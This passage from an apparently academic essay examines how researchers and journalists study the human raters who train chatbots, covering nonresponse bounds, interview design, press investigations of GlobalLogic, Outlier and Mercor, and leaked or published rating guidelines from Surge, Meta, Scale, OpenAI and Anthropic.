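Equidem counted the people who declined to talk, which is unusual and useful. Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee report that 75 of 105 workers declined in Colombia and 68 of 110 in Kenya. If everyone else took part, the researchers heard from 72 of the 215 people they approached, or about a third.

Suppose 80% of those participants said they had changed a rating to please a reviewer. (The 80% is invented.) The true share among everyone approached depends on the people who declined. If none of them had done this, the share would be at its lowest, and if all of them had, at its highest. With r for the fraction who took part and p for the fraction of participants reporting the practice:

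Lowest share = p × r = 0.80 × 72/215 ≈ 27%

Highest share = p × r + (1 − r) = 0.80 × 72/215 + 143/215 ≈ 93%

| | Approached | Declined | Took part | Possible share if 80% of participants report the practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 105 | 75 | 30 | 23% to 94% |
| Kenya | 110 | 68 | 42 | 31% to 92% |
| Both | 215 | 143 | 72 | 27% to 93% |

The gap between the two limits equals the refusal rate, here about 67 percentage points. Interviewing ten times as many people would not narrow it if two-thirds still refused. The calculation also covers only the workers Equidem approached, who may differ from other data workers in the same countries.

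A researcher can narrow the range by making an assumption about the people who refused. If between 50% and 90% of them had changed ratings, the overall share would be between 60% and 87%. That assumption is hard to defend. People who refuse because they fear breaking a rule may also be the most obedient raters, in which case the true figure would be above 80%. It would be lower if people refused because they were content and had nothing to report.

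It would be better to put a single anonymous question, with no mention of employer or project, to everyone who declines. If 43 of the 143 refusers answered it, the range would shrink from 67 points to 47. The researcher could also ask why they declined, since the explanation that they feared their NDAs came from organizers and union leaders, not from the refusers themselves.

Another possible reason for the refusals is that Equidem approached content moderators as well as labelers, and a moderator may not want to go over violent material again. Interviewing can be distressing too, as it was for Botlhokwa Ranta, a worker in the Data Workers' Inquiry who interviewed migrant women at Sama about sexual violence. She found their stories so distressing that the organizers brought in a trauma therapist. Raters who compare chatbot answers about recipes and tax returns might be more willing to talk,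 so the refusal rates for Colombia and Kenya should not be used to estimate theirs.

The other studies give no comparable figures. Nobody knows how many people saw the link to the US survey and ignored it. AlgorithmWatch interviewed roughly a quarter of the workers it contacted, but some of the rest may never have seen the message.

### Recruitment, memory and caution

Most of these studies depended on unions and worker forums, the easiest places to find raters. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) also relied on an NGO and a union of African data workers. People who join such groups may have more grievances than those who don't, or may be better at describing them. The studies probably miss newcomers and people who quit after a week.

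This kind of recruitment can also bring the same few people into several sources. Fuentes Anaya, who made the animated film, is the Venezuelan labeler whom Rojas interviewed about unpaid wages. Kenya's Data Labelers Association partners with the Data Workers' Inquiry, and the association's vice-president is quoted by Equidem's researchers. A reader who treats the film, the article and the essay as separate confirmations could be counting one circle of acquaintances more than once.

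A rater is likely to remember the afternoon when a reviewer overturned her decision, but not the 200 comparisons that passed without comment. In an interview or survey, she may therefore overestimate how often she disagreed with the guidelines. She may also describe her reasons more neatly than she understood them at the time.

Nondisclosure agreements also limit what workers tell interviewers. Jacobin's *The Hidden Human Cost of AI Moderation* (2025) opens with a content moderator in Colombia telling researchers that even talking in therapy brought a fear of violating the NDA. Someone that careful will tell an interviewer very little about a task. Less anxious raters still cannot quote the prompt, the answers or the rule, so they describe their judgments in general terms.

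General terms can hide what an ethnographer wants to know. Two raters might both say that they "put safety first" on medical questions. In the case of the heart tablets, one might mean that an untreated heart condition is dangerous and choose answer A, while the other means that hidden drugs are dangerous and chooses answer B. An interviewer who recorded only the phrase would wrongly report that they agreed.

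### Invented cases and former raters

An interviewer can get around this by writing her own prompt and two answers, like those about the heart tablets, so that nothing on the page belongs to a client. She asks the rater to choose an answer and explain the choice aloud, then changes one detail at a time to see whether the rater switches from B to A. In one version, the father has dementia and the daughter is his legal guardian. In another, a pharmacist has confirmed that the tablets are safe to crush. A rater who switches only in the second case was probably thinking about the drug, even if she gave respect as her reason.

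The interviewer can also ask which answer the rater thinks is better in each case, and which she would submit at work. If 12 of 20 raters think A is better but only 5 would submit it, at least 7 of those 12 expect to override their own view. The two questions would roughly measure how often raters expect to do this, which existing interviews only describe. Neither the US survey nor the inquiry's published method includes such a test.

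Question order matters because a rater who has just given her own opinion may want to appear consistent. The interviewer can reverse the order for half the raters and shuffle the cases. Eckman and colleagues' short course for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) gives similar advice for labeling tasks. It also recommends testing the wording beforehand and avoiding leading questions. Raters would answer "Would you lie to please your reviewer?" differently from "Which would you submit?"

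Raters may show more independence on invented cases than they do at work, because they are not tired or timed and their income does not depend on the answer. An interviewer could add a five-minute limit or a small bonus for matching a reviewer, but she could not reasonably threaten a rater's livelihood. Her cases may also be tidier or more dramatic than real prompts. Asking what a rater would submit at work also comes close to asking for the guidelines. Under terms as broad as Claru AI's, explaining the choice could be a breach even though the case is fictional, so the interviewer should accept the choice without pressing for the rule behind it.

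Former raters can speak with less fear of losing tasks, and there are many of them, since the median respondent to the US survey had been with their current employer for only a year. The former Outlier worker who described the appeals gave one of the clearest accounts of reviewing in that study. But former raters still have a duty of secrecy. They may also resent the company, especially if it suspended them, and they may remember rules that the client has since replaced.

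An interviewer could reduce these problems by giving the same invented cases to current raters and to people who left the same project in the past few months. If both groups predict that a reviewer would reject the same answer, resentment and fading memory are less likely to explain the prediction. Both groups could still be wrong, since they may not have seen the client's final decision.

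## What journalism has established

Reporters have described the inside of several rating projects that no ethnographer has entered. The coverage began in January 2023, when Billy Perrigo wrote in TIME about the Sama workers who labeled toxic text for OpenAI. He interviewed four of them and read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips. That June, New York Magazine and The Verge published Dzieza's *AI Is a Lot of Work*, the source of much of what the public knows about Surge AI, Remotasks and the Sparrow project. Later investigations also rely mostly on a small number of workers, many of them anonymous, and some internal documents.

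### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

In September 2025 the Guardian published Varsha Bansal's investigation of GlobalLogic, whose raters check the answers of Google's Gemini. Bansal drew on accounts from ten current and former workers. One of them, Rachael Sawyer, spoke under her own name and said she had to finish each task within 10 minutes. Another rater said the time allowed had dropped from 30 minutes to 15. ArnoldIT's *AI Has a Secret* (2025), a commentary on the investigation, reports that workers also told Bansal the emphasis moved to quality after Google's AI recommended glue on pizza, but that managers were soon stressing speed again.

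Sawyer also said that a moral rule about racial slurs changed in February 2025. Before then, she said, the model could not use a slur at all. Afterward it could repeat one the user had typed, but still could not produce one itself. If a man quoted a slur that a neighbor had shouted at him and asked how to respond, an answer that repeated the word would have broken only the old rule. The new rule makes the model's responsibility depend on who used the word first, a view that a rater may not share.

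Google told the Guardian that its policy on hate speech had not changed. Since December 2024, its published policy on prohibited uses has allowed exceptions for educational or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. Google and Sawyer could both be right, because a company can keep its general policy and still give raters looser instructions.

TechCrunch had reported another change on the same project in December 2024, based on internal correspondence. Under the old rule, quoted by Android Authority, GlobalLogic's raters skipped a task if they lacked "critical expertise" in a subject such as coding or math. Under the new one, they had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note about what they didn't know. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing or the content was harmful. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors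 to review AI responses outside their area* reports that the change came from Google through GlobalLogic, and gives a cardiology question as an example of what raters could no longer skip.

A rater with no medical training could probably have skipped the case of the father's heart tablets under the old rule. Under the new one, she would judge whether each answer respects the father and responds to his daughter, but not whether crushing the tablets is safe. Her score would still count as a rating of the whole answer unless someone read her note.

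Google did not deny the change. Kowatek's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini’s AI answers* reprints the company's statement to Engadget, which said that its raters do many kinds of work across its products and provide valuable feedback. Google has also said that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms and are used in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. Raters at GlobalLogic, however, generally describe their job as training Gemini. If Google is right, Sawyer's decisions about slurs went into a test score rather than a reward model, although a lab would presumably change a model that scored badly. Neither the raters nor the reporters could see whether the ratings were used for testing or training.

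### Outlier and Mercor

The Guardian again relied on ten workers, in the UK, the US and Australia, for *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* (Down, 2026), an investigation of Outlier. Aisha Down also saw videos and screenshots of some of their tasks. Much of the work they described was collecting data rather than rating answers. Seven had searched other people's Instagram and Facebook accounts, some of which belonged to children, and tagged individuals with their names, locations and friends.

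Several of these workers had moral doubts about the task. One tried to use only photos of celebrities and public figures. Another would not submit photos of friends or family. A third felt uncomfortable about including children but pointed out that the training materials had children in them. This worker seems to have used a training example to settle a question that no written rule addressed, so a fieldworker studying moral interpretation would want to see such examples as well as the rules.

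A Scale AI spokesperson answered Down with a general statement about flexible work and transparent pay. An unnamed source at the company said that taskers did not review private accounts, that Scale did use children's public social media data, and that the source was not aware of any task that involved labeling people's ages. That last claim does little to rebut Down's reporting, because Down had seen a task in which workers put photos from a person's Facebook account in order of age.

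The dispute over copyright is harder to settle because the workers and the company source are all anonymous. The source said Scale did not ask contributors to use copyrighted artwork. The instructions Down saw called for images by human artists and ruled out AI-generated ones. That fits the workers' account of taking pictures from artists' social media pages, but it doesn't show that Scale told them to ignore copyright.

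Dzieza wrote about the subject again in 2026, in a feature on Mercor. He interviewed more than 30 workers on Mercor and similar platforms, and most asked for pseudonyms. Some write rubrics and others grade those rubrics. One worker, Katya, evaluated what seemed to be real users' conversations with a chatbot, checking, among other things, whether its tone was appropriate. A Texan with a master's degree in divinity used Surge AI's platform to teach voice models to sound different to a user whose dog had died than to one planning a trip.

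According to a television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris, when workers asked in Slack how to handle a problem, a manager might reply with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the words "Use your judgment." Chris believed that anyone who judged wrong would be fired. Miceli and Posada had found the same double message in instructions for platform workers in Venezuela.

Mercor spokesperson Heidi Hagberg told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. She accepted that projects stop suddenly and disputed only whether workers should have been surprised.

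In a first-person account excerpted by Longreads (2026), the screenwriter Ruth Fowler says that four platforms hired and fired her on seven projects between February and April 2026. She also describes waiting in line on a 24-hour Zoom call to discuss a task with a reviewer. A fieldworker who could sit in on that call might hear more disputes over unclear cases in a day than an interviewer would collect in a month.

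### How reporters reach raters

Many raters quoted in the press had already decided to speak publicly. Michigan Public (2023) covered a rally where Google raters brought a petition with more than 850 signatures, and quoted a woman who had worked as a rater for seven years and had flown in from Kansas. The Nation (2025) interviewed organizers at GlobalLogic, including Sawyer, after the company fired Ricardo Levario.

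Vendors also recruit writers, so some journalists get into the work without seeking it out. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026), the science writer John Horgan prints an email inviting him to join Mercor, where generalists write prompts and grade models' reasoning. If he accepts, he will presumably have to sign the same nondisclosure agreements as other workers.

Raters who talk risk losing their jobs. Privacy International's *Hidden humans make artificial intelligence* recounts that Appen fired several raters who were organizing or speaking out, and reversed the decision only after their union complained to the National Labor Relations Board. A reporter can offer raters anonymity, backed by a newspaper's lawyers. Most US states also have shield laws, which limit when a court can make a journalist identify a source.

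Academics can also promise confidentiality, but their legal protection is less certain than journalists'. In 1998 a US appeals court refused to make two business professors give Microsoft their interviews with employees of its competitor Netscape. Another court might decide differently, and a university may be less willing than a newspaper to pay for the legal defense.

Reporters don't usually need a site agreement. A newspaper that receives a screenshot from a rater has no contract with the vendor, although the rater does. Editors and often lawyers review the story, but no ethics committee has to approve the questions in advance. TechCrunch was therefore able to report the new rule on skipping tasks about a week after GlobalLogic announced it. Scheuerman needed about a year to recruit participants for a single study, during which Google could have changed the rule again.

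Not having a review committee also has a drawback, because a committee would ask what happens to coworkers whose Slack messages end up in a story. Reporters have to think of that question themselves.

### Checking a rater's account

Because anyone can claim to have trained Gemini, a careful reporter will ask for a contract, a payslip or messages from the project, compare the account with those of other workers, and put the allegations to the company. The Washington Post's investigation of Remotasks in the Philippines used interviews, internal messages, payment records and financial statements, according to Pixel Envy's *Behind the ‘A.I.’ Boom, an Army of Workers in ‘Digital Sweatshops’*. If a worker says the company withheld her wages, payment records can prove it without relying on her memory.

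A screenshot can prove that a rater saw a certain prompt, and a leaked document can prove that a rule was in force, but no comparable record exists of a rater's moral reasoning. Reporters have only her word for why she chose one answer over another, and they can't check it any better than academic interviewers can.

Protecting a source also removes details that an ethnographer needs. If a reporter printed an unusual prompt with its date and project name, the vendor could look up who had rated it, so the reporter describes the prompt in general terms or drops it. Dzieza found that workers talking among themselves also disguise project code names with further code names, such as "Poe" for "Raven". One Mercor agreement lets workers say little more than that they provide expertise in some field for "a top AI lab". Readers often learn how a rater felt about a rule without seeing any answer she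 applied it to.

### What makes a story

Editors choose stories about harm and conflict more readily than stories about ordinary work. Online Journalism Awards' *The invisible labor of AI*, the prize entry for two of Dzieza's Mercor stories, says that he "pulls back the curtain on the very human cost of AI." Exposing that cost is a legitimate aim, but it affects which people a reporter looks for and which quotations stay in the story. A rater whose work is routine and slightly dull, such as comparing summaries of tax forms, is unlikely to appear.

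Some coverage also reports high pay. In Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), a Mercor contractor and others praise the money, and Dzieza met a playwright who earned $10,000 a month. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour and more, but also calls even elite workers "expendable cogs".

Routine judgment gets less attention. The best examples are in the Reuters Institute's article on journalists who train AI. Khaleda Khan, who worked for xAI on its chatbot Grok, traced how the model had reached its answers and corrected invented facts about politics and crime. Darius Osborne checked AI-generated videos for Meta, looking for visual errors and inappropriate content. But the article is about their careers and doesn't explain how Osborne decided what was inappropriate.

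Small samples also limit what journalism can show. Fortune (2025) reports that Business Insider interviewed four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots. The workers said users' unredacted personal data turned up more often on Meta's projects than on similar projects for other companies. Four accounts can establish that reviewers saw such data, but not how much more common it was on Meta's projects.

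The same goes for the seven out of ten Outlier workers who had searched social media accounts. Even if Down had picked the ten at random, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share among all Outlier workers would run from about 35% to 93%. She had no list of workers to pick from, so the uncertainty is greater.

Readers also can't see the interview notes, so they can't tell whether a worker raised the subject of slurs herself or was answering a leading question. A researcher could ask the reporter how she found her sources, how many people turned her down and whether the sources knew one another. The reporter could probably answer all of these questions without exposing anyone.

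### One report counted several times

Other outlets quickly retell a successful investigation. Tangermann summarized Bansal's findings for Futurism, and Eastern Eye did the same with Down's. These versions bring the story to more readers, but they don't add interviews with more raters. They can also change the wording. Techzine says GlobalLogic's old rule required "crucial" expertise, while Android Authority says "critical". That difference is harmless, but if a retelling replaced "harmful" with "offensive", a researcher could end up interpreting a word that wasn't in the raters' instructions.

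Separate investigations may also share sources. Sawyer appears in both The Nation and the Guardian, which readers can tell only because she used her name. Anonymous raters quoted in different newspapers could be the same person.

Academics unintentionally make the problem worse. Reporters ask them to explain workers' accounts, and other academics then cite the article. AFP, the French news agency, reported that GlobalLogic had dismissed almost 250 people. The same article quoted the sociologist Antonio Casilli, who calls data labelers a "digital underclass", and Casilli reposted it on his website. SOMO, the Dutch organization that published Silva's study, cites media reports for the GlobalLogic dismissals. Tech Policy Press cites SOMO's count of almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labeling.

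None of this is improper, but a scholar who cited AFP, Casilli's website and SOMO for the dismissals might be citing the same few workers and their union three times. Citing AFP for the phrase "digital underclass" would present a colleague's opinion as a news agency's finding.

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and one good report triples the odds in its favor. After three independent reports, the odds are 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. If two of the three only repeat the first, the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. A researcher should therefore trace each report back to whoever saw the event or the document before counting it as separate evidence.

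### Which claims have independent support

The evidence for time pressure is strong. In 2023 Bloomberg interviewed people at Appen and Accenture who, as Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* put it, reviewed answers by Google's chatbot Bard "at breakneck speeds". Bansal heard similar complaints at GlobalLogic two years later. At Mercor, one of Dzieza's interviewees saw the target time for a task fall from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT for help. Union campaigns may connect some of the Google sources, but Mercor is a different vendor with different clients.

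Several reporters have independently found that projects end without warning, and Mercor doesn't dispute this. Unclear or changing instructions appear in TechCrunch's documents, in Bansal's and Dzieza's interviews, and in the US survey of 160 data workers.

TechCrunch's documents and Bansal's interviews show raters judging subjects they didn't understand. But both sources concern one project, Gemini at GlobalLogic, and other projects recruit doctors and lawyers to avoid this problem. The reporting doesn't establish whether the rule on skipping tasks applied at other vendors or still applies at GlobalLogic.

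Other claims each rest on a single investigation. Only Down's investigation establishes that Outlier workers tagged children's photos, and the comparison between Meta and other clients comes from the four workers in Business Insider's investigation. No investigation has measured how often raters submit a judgment they think is wrong.

The claim that the rule on slurs was loosened also comes from one investigation of one project, and Google disputes that its policy changed. This claim is the most important one for a study of moral interpretation because it concerns what raters had to count as harmful. Comparing the guidelines from before and after February 2025 would show whether the wording changed, but not how raters applied it.

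## What leaked and published guidelines reveal

Rating guidelines could show whether Google loosened its rule on slurs, as Sawyer said. Reporters have obtained guidelines from several other projects, and some labs publish their own. These documents give the exact wording of moral rules, which raters in interviews can only describe from memory and are often afraid to repeat. A researcher still has to find out whether raters actually worked under a document, and the labs wrote some of the published ones for other readers.

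### Surge AI's safety guidance and website list

Surge AI left its 83-page "Updated Safety Guidance" in a Google Doc that anyone with the link could read. According to Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025), the document, last updated on July 16, 2024, covers hate speech, violence, sexual content and medical advice. Raters learn in the introduction that most of the changes let chatbots do more than before.

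Inc. quotes several rulings on example prompts. A chatbot should refuse if a user asks "how do I break into an office building?" but may give a general explanation if the user asks how people do it. It should refuse to write an essay accusing gay people of pushing an agenda. It may tell a joke about gay people if the joke isn't insulting, because the user could be looking for inoffensive humor. Raters should mark claims about AI taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety".

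Under the burglary ruling, a rater can judge a question by its grammar without knowing who asked it. The wording doesn't reliably show intent, because a novelist might write "how do I" and a careful burglar would write "how do people". The ruling on jokes leaves more to the rater, who no longer has to decide whether the request is harmful but must decide whether the joke is insulting.

Medical advice is "always prohibited", and the chatbot should send the user to a healthcare professional. This rules out answer A, which explains how to crush the father's heart tablets. A rater could therefore choose answer B without considering the father's right to refuse treatment.

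Surge took the document offline after Inc. contacted the company. A spokesperson said it was several years old and "purely for our internal research", and that its examples were provocative so that models could learn what danger looks like.

The same month, Business Insider's *Here’s the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic’s AI* (Price, 2025) described a Surge spreadsheet of websites that raters could and could not use while fine-tuning Anthropic's models. The article reports more than 120 permitted sites, including Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports that Surge barred more than 50, including Reddit, The New York Times and Stanford University. Tom's Guide guesses that copyright was the reason, but many of the permitted sites also restrict their content, and the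 Mayo Clinic, Cornell and Morningstar told Business Insider they had no agreement with Anthropic.

The list affects which authorities a rater can rely on when a moral choice depends on a fact, although it contains no moral rules. A rater checking whether a heart tablet was safe to crush could consult the Mayo Clinic but not Stanford.

Anthropic said that a vendor had created the list without its involvement. beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI* reports that the company had not known of the list until that day and could not validate its contents. Surge declined to comment on who had created the list. Surge locked the files and said it restricts documents by project and access level "where possible".

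### Meta's content standards

In August 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they build and train Meta's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

The standards allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. They prohibited hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people for characteristics such as race. One example they listed as acceptable was a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. A chatbot could write a false story about a living royal having a sexually transmitted infection if it added that the story was untrue. It could also produce a picture of someone punching an elderly man, as long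 as the picture showed no death or gore.

Meta noted in the document that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". In preference rating, a minimum standard like this helps a rater reject answers but not choose between two that pass. For example, Meta prohibited definitive medical advice in words such as "I recommend". If answer A only describes how people crush tablets, both answers might pass, and the contractor would need some other reason to prefer one. Because the standard is only a minimum, a researcher also shouldn't read Meta's examples as showing what the company thought was good.

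Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Reuters that producing troubling content differs morally from letting a user post it. Raters who used to moderate social media may have learned their idea of acceptable speech from posts written by people, and Meta's standards don't show whether the company trained them to judge a chatbot differently.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages about children erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and said Meta removed them after Reuters asked about the document. He said the company had not revised other passages that Reuters raised. Meta declined to release the updated version.

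### Scale AI's files and OpenAI's Project Lily

Scale AI, which owns Outlier, also kept project documents in public Google Docs. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider reviewed 85 of them, totaling thousands of pages. They contained instructions, training data and other material from work for Google, Meta and xAI, including at least seven confidential manuals for Google projects. Inc. reports that Scale began restricting access after the story appeared. The training data could be as useful as the manuals for studying moral interpretation, because worked examples show how someone applied a rule.

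The largest recent leak concerns OpenAI. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, drew on instruction guides, Slack channels and real prompts to describe how hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's answers to users. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user wants, and rates and critiques several answers. Sometimes the contractor also sees a summary of the user's earlier conversations.

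A contractor who writes the summary is already making a moral interpretation. One contractor might write that the daughter wants to deceive her father, and another that she wants to keep him alive. They would probably then prefer different answers.

One guide describes an excellent response as helpful, accurate, clear, natural and "appropriately warm". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which summarizes Cox's reporting, adds that ChatGPT must not claim human experience with phrases like "I know what that's like". A frightened user might find that phrase comforting, so contractors have to look for warmth in answers that don't pretend to share the user's feelings. One reviewer said that the rules change constantly and often conflict.

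The hardest moral cases may never be rated on this project, because contractors must escalate tasks with potential safety concerns. A contractor might escalate the heart tablets case for that reason. Contractors also don't grade accuracy beyond obvious mistakes, so one who kept the task might rate the two answers for tone without considering whether crushing the tablets is dangerous.

OpenAI told Cox that it uses a model to remove personal information from conversations before contractors see them. It acknowledges that the model can miss some details.

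### Rules that the companies publish

OpenAI included excerpts from its labelers' instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its paper on InstructGPT. Labelers judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and for most tasks they had to put truth and harmlessness first. They could prefer a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, but not in high-stakes areas such as medical advice. In borderline cases, they asked themselves which answer they would rather receive from an assistant helping them with the task.

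These instructions could support either answer about the tablets. The caution over medical advice favors B. But a labeler who considers the case borderline would answer the last question from the daughter's position rather than the father's, and may well choose A.

In February 2023, OpenAI also published part of its guidelines for the people who reviewed ChatGPT's answers. According to *‘I can’t answer that’* (Kopytoff, 2023), the chatbot should refuse requests for porn. On subjects such as racism, it should describe other people's views without judging a group to be good or bad.

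Anthropic gave its workers much more freedom. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, although they did tell them that "lying isn't helpful". The researchers hoped that diverse views would be as valuable as a smaller, carefully checked dataset. But by the time they chose which workers to keep, roughly 20 had produced about 80% of the data. They chose mainly by how varied and sophisticated the workers' conversations were, so Anthropic was relying on the moral intuitions of a small group of people who wrote well.

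Bai and colleagues also had workers judge helpfulness and harmfulness in separate tasks. In one, workers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke it and chose the more *harmful* answer. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes the same division. A worker who found one answer both more useful and more dangerous could choose it in either task without ever deciding which consideration mattered more.

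Google publishes the guidelines for its search raters, who judge the quality of web pages and how well results meet a searcher's needs. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, writes that Google has thousands of these raters and that they also help test its AI results. The guidelines reserve the lowest quality rating for harmful or untrustworthy pages, and set higher standards for subjects such as health and money. They are a good source on how Google explains harm to raters. But they cover pages meant for anyone who searches, so they are less useful for judging what a chatbot says about crushing tablets to a woman who has said that she means to deceive her father.

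OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow such rules, notes that the Spec combines firm limits with subjective traits such as empathy, and includes examples of good and bad answers. When OpenAI released the first version in May 2024, it said that researchers and data labelers would use it, so the Spec was not written only for raters.

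Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly for the model itself, and they generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. They warn that a model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Surge's ban on medical advice seems open to the same objection. The constitution also asks Claude to give weight to the interests of people other than the user, presumably including the father.

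| Text | Leaked or published | Written for |
|---|---|---|
| Surge's safety guidance | Leaked, 2025 | Raters |
| Surge's website list | Leaked, 2025 | Raters |
| Meta's content standards | Leaked, 2025 | Staff and contractors |
| Project Lily guides | Leaked, 2026 | Raters |
| InstructGPT instructions | Published in part, 2022 | Raters |
| Anthropic's task instructions | Published in part, 2022 | Raters |
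| ChatGPT reviewer guidelines | Published in part, 2023 | Raters |
| Google's search guidelines | Published and regularly revised | Search raters |
| Model Spec | Published, 2024 onward | The public, OpenAI's researchers and raters |
| Claude's constitution | Published, 2026 | Claude |

The oldest published texts about chatbots are instructions for raters. The newer ones describe the model a lab wants, and a researcher can't assume that raters ever read them. Anthropic, though, aims to keep its other guidance consistent with its constitution. If a guideline for its raters leaked, a researcher could compare it with the constitution to see whether any moral rules had changed by the time they reached the vendor.

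### Five tests for a leaked document

Before relying on a leaked document, a researcher should ask whether it is genuine, when it was in force, which project it covered, who wrote it, and whether raters followed it.

Meta confirmed that its standards were authentic. Anthropic's statement about the website list neither confirmed nor denied that the list was real. Surge's reaction is better evidence of authenticity, since the company locked the files and promised to look into how they had become accessible. Strangers could edit some of Scale's files, so even a genuine file might contain a sentence that nobody at Scale or its clients wrote. Such changes could be found in a file's edit history but not in a screenshot.

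The dates of guidelines need similar care. Meta removed the passages about children in August 2025, so a contractor working that July may have followed rules that no longer applied in September. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reports that Meta later stopped its chatbots from discussing romance and self-harm with teenagers. That shows a change in the product, but not what instructions contractors then had. A file's date is usually that of its last edit, which may only have corrected a typo. Dated chat messages that mention a rule are better evidence that raters were using it.

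Readers can easily assume that a document applies to more people than it does. Project Lily has hundreds of contractors, but *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) cites an internal document suggesting that OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand. Most of those contractors may never have seen the rule about "I know what that's like".

Who wrote a guideline affects what raters' judgments mean. On Coyne's extension account, raters judge as the lab's own staff would. If Surge wrote the website list without Anthropic's knowledge, raters who obeyed it were following Surge's idea of what Anthropic wanted. Meta's standards are much better evidence of a lab's own moral decisions because Meta's senior staff approved them.

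Even a genuine, current rule may have little effect on the ratings. OpenAI's contractors are not allowed to use AI to do their work, but several lost their jobs for doing so. Reviewers are told to look at the overall pattern of a contractor's work and not to tell contractors why they suspect AI. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task.

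Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they picked answers at random or deliberately chose the worst ones. The contractor doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating. Suppose 80% of careful raters would choose answer B about the tablets. If one rater in ten chooses at random, B's share falls to 77%. If one in ten always chooses A out of spite, it falls to 72%. Either figure would look like ordinary moral disagreement. If the lab collected only one rating for each prompt, there would be no other ratings to offset a saboteur's.

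### A passage from Surge's guidance

In the introduction to its safety guidance, Surge tells raters that if they mark an answer unsafe but personally think it would be fine, they "may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it".

The passage is almost certainly genuine, since Surge's spokesperson discussed the document as the company's own. The passage's date is less clear. In July 2025 Surge called the document several years old, but it had last been updated only a year earlier. Both could be true if Surge kept revising an old file, in which case the passage could come from any version.

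Nobody has established which project the guidance covered. Inc. lists Google and OpenAI among Surge's clients, and Futurism's retelling mentions Anthropic's Claude. Neither article shows that any of these companies used the guidance. Surge's claim that the guidance was for internal research may be correct, because research projects need raters too. The "we" who changed the rules could be Surge or a client whose policy Surge was passing on. There is also no evidence of whether raters followed the advice.

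The passage suggests that some raters were setting aside their own views, or that whoever wrote it expected them to. Gonzalo, the Venezuelan worker, considered a post hateful but believed the client would not. Surge's raters, by contrast, apparently expected the rules to be stricter than they were. Raters who try to please a client may therefore not always become more permissive.

Surge treated raters' personal views as clues to what the rules meant rather than as a basis for their ratings. A rater who disagreed with a rule was supposed to check first whether she had misunderstood it. This is closest to the extension account. A rater's moral sense is useful to Surge if it matches the policy, but the passage gives her no authority to change the policy.

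Inc. also quotes no similar advice for a rater who thinks an answer is harmful although the rules allow it. This makes sense in a document meant to loosen the rules, but it would affect the data, because only raters who were stricter than their own consciences would have a reason to reconsider.

Suppose a rater thinks answer A is fine but marks it unsafe because Surge prohibits all medical advice. After reading the introduction, she might decide that she has been overthinking it and that hiding a tablet in food is a question about cooking, or she might take "always prohibited" literally. The introduction gives her reason to doubt her first reading, but she can't tell from it which rule she got wrong, and another equally careful rater could reach the opposite conclusion.

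The passage could also change the ratings without changing the rater's morals. Suppose she marks 30 of 100 answers unsafe, including ten that she thinks are safe. If the passage persuades her to reverse those ten, her total falls to 20. Someone who saw only the ratings might conclude that she had become more tolerant of harm.

A researcher can't learn from the document how many raters behaved this way, or what they meant by "fine", which could mean harmless, or harmful but worth giving. It is also unclear whether reviewers accepted the looser reading. If reviewers kept marking down anyone who let a doubtful answer through, raters would have learned to ignore the introduction. To find out, the researcher would need reviewers' comments from before and after the change, or interviews with raters who had used the guidance. An experiment in which new raters apply the leaked rules would show only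 how those raters read them.

### The ethics of using leaked guidelines

The public interest was strongest in Meta's case, because senior staff had approved rules that put children at risk and the company changed them once a reporter asked about them. Edward Markey, a US senator, cited the Reuters report in a letter to Meta, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* records a prize for the two reporters' wider coverage of the company. Willison (2025), in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, gives a more general reason to use such documents, which is that they are some of the best available evidence of how chatbots can be expected to behave. Willison still finds it understandable that Meta kept its standards confidential.

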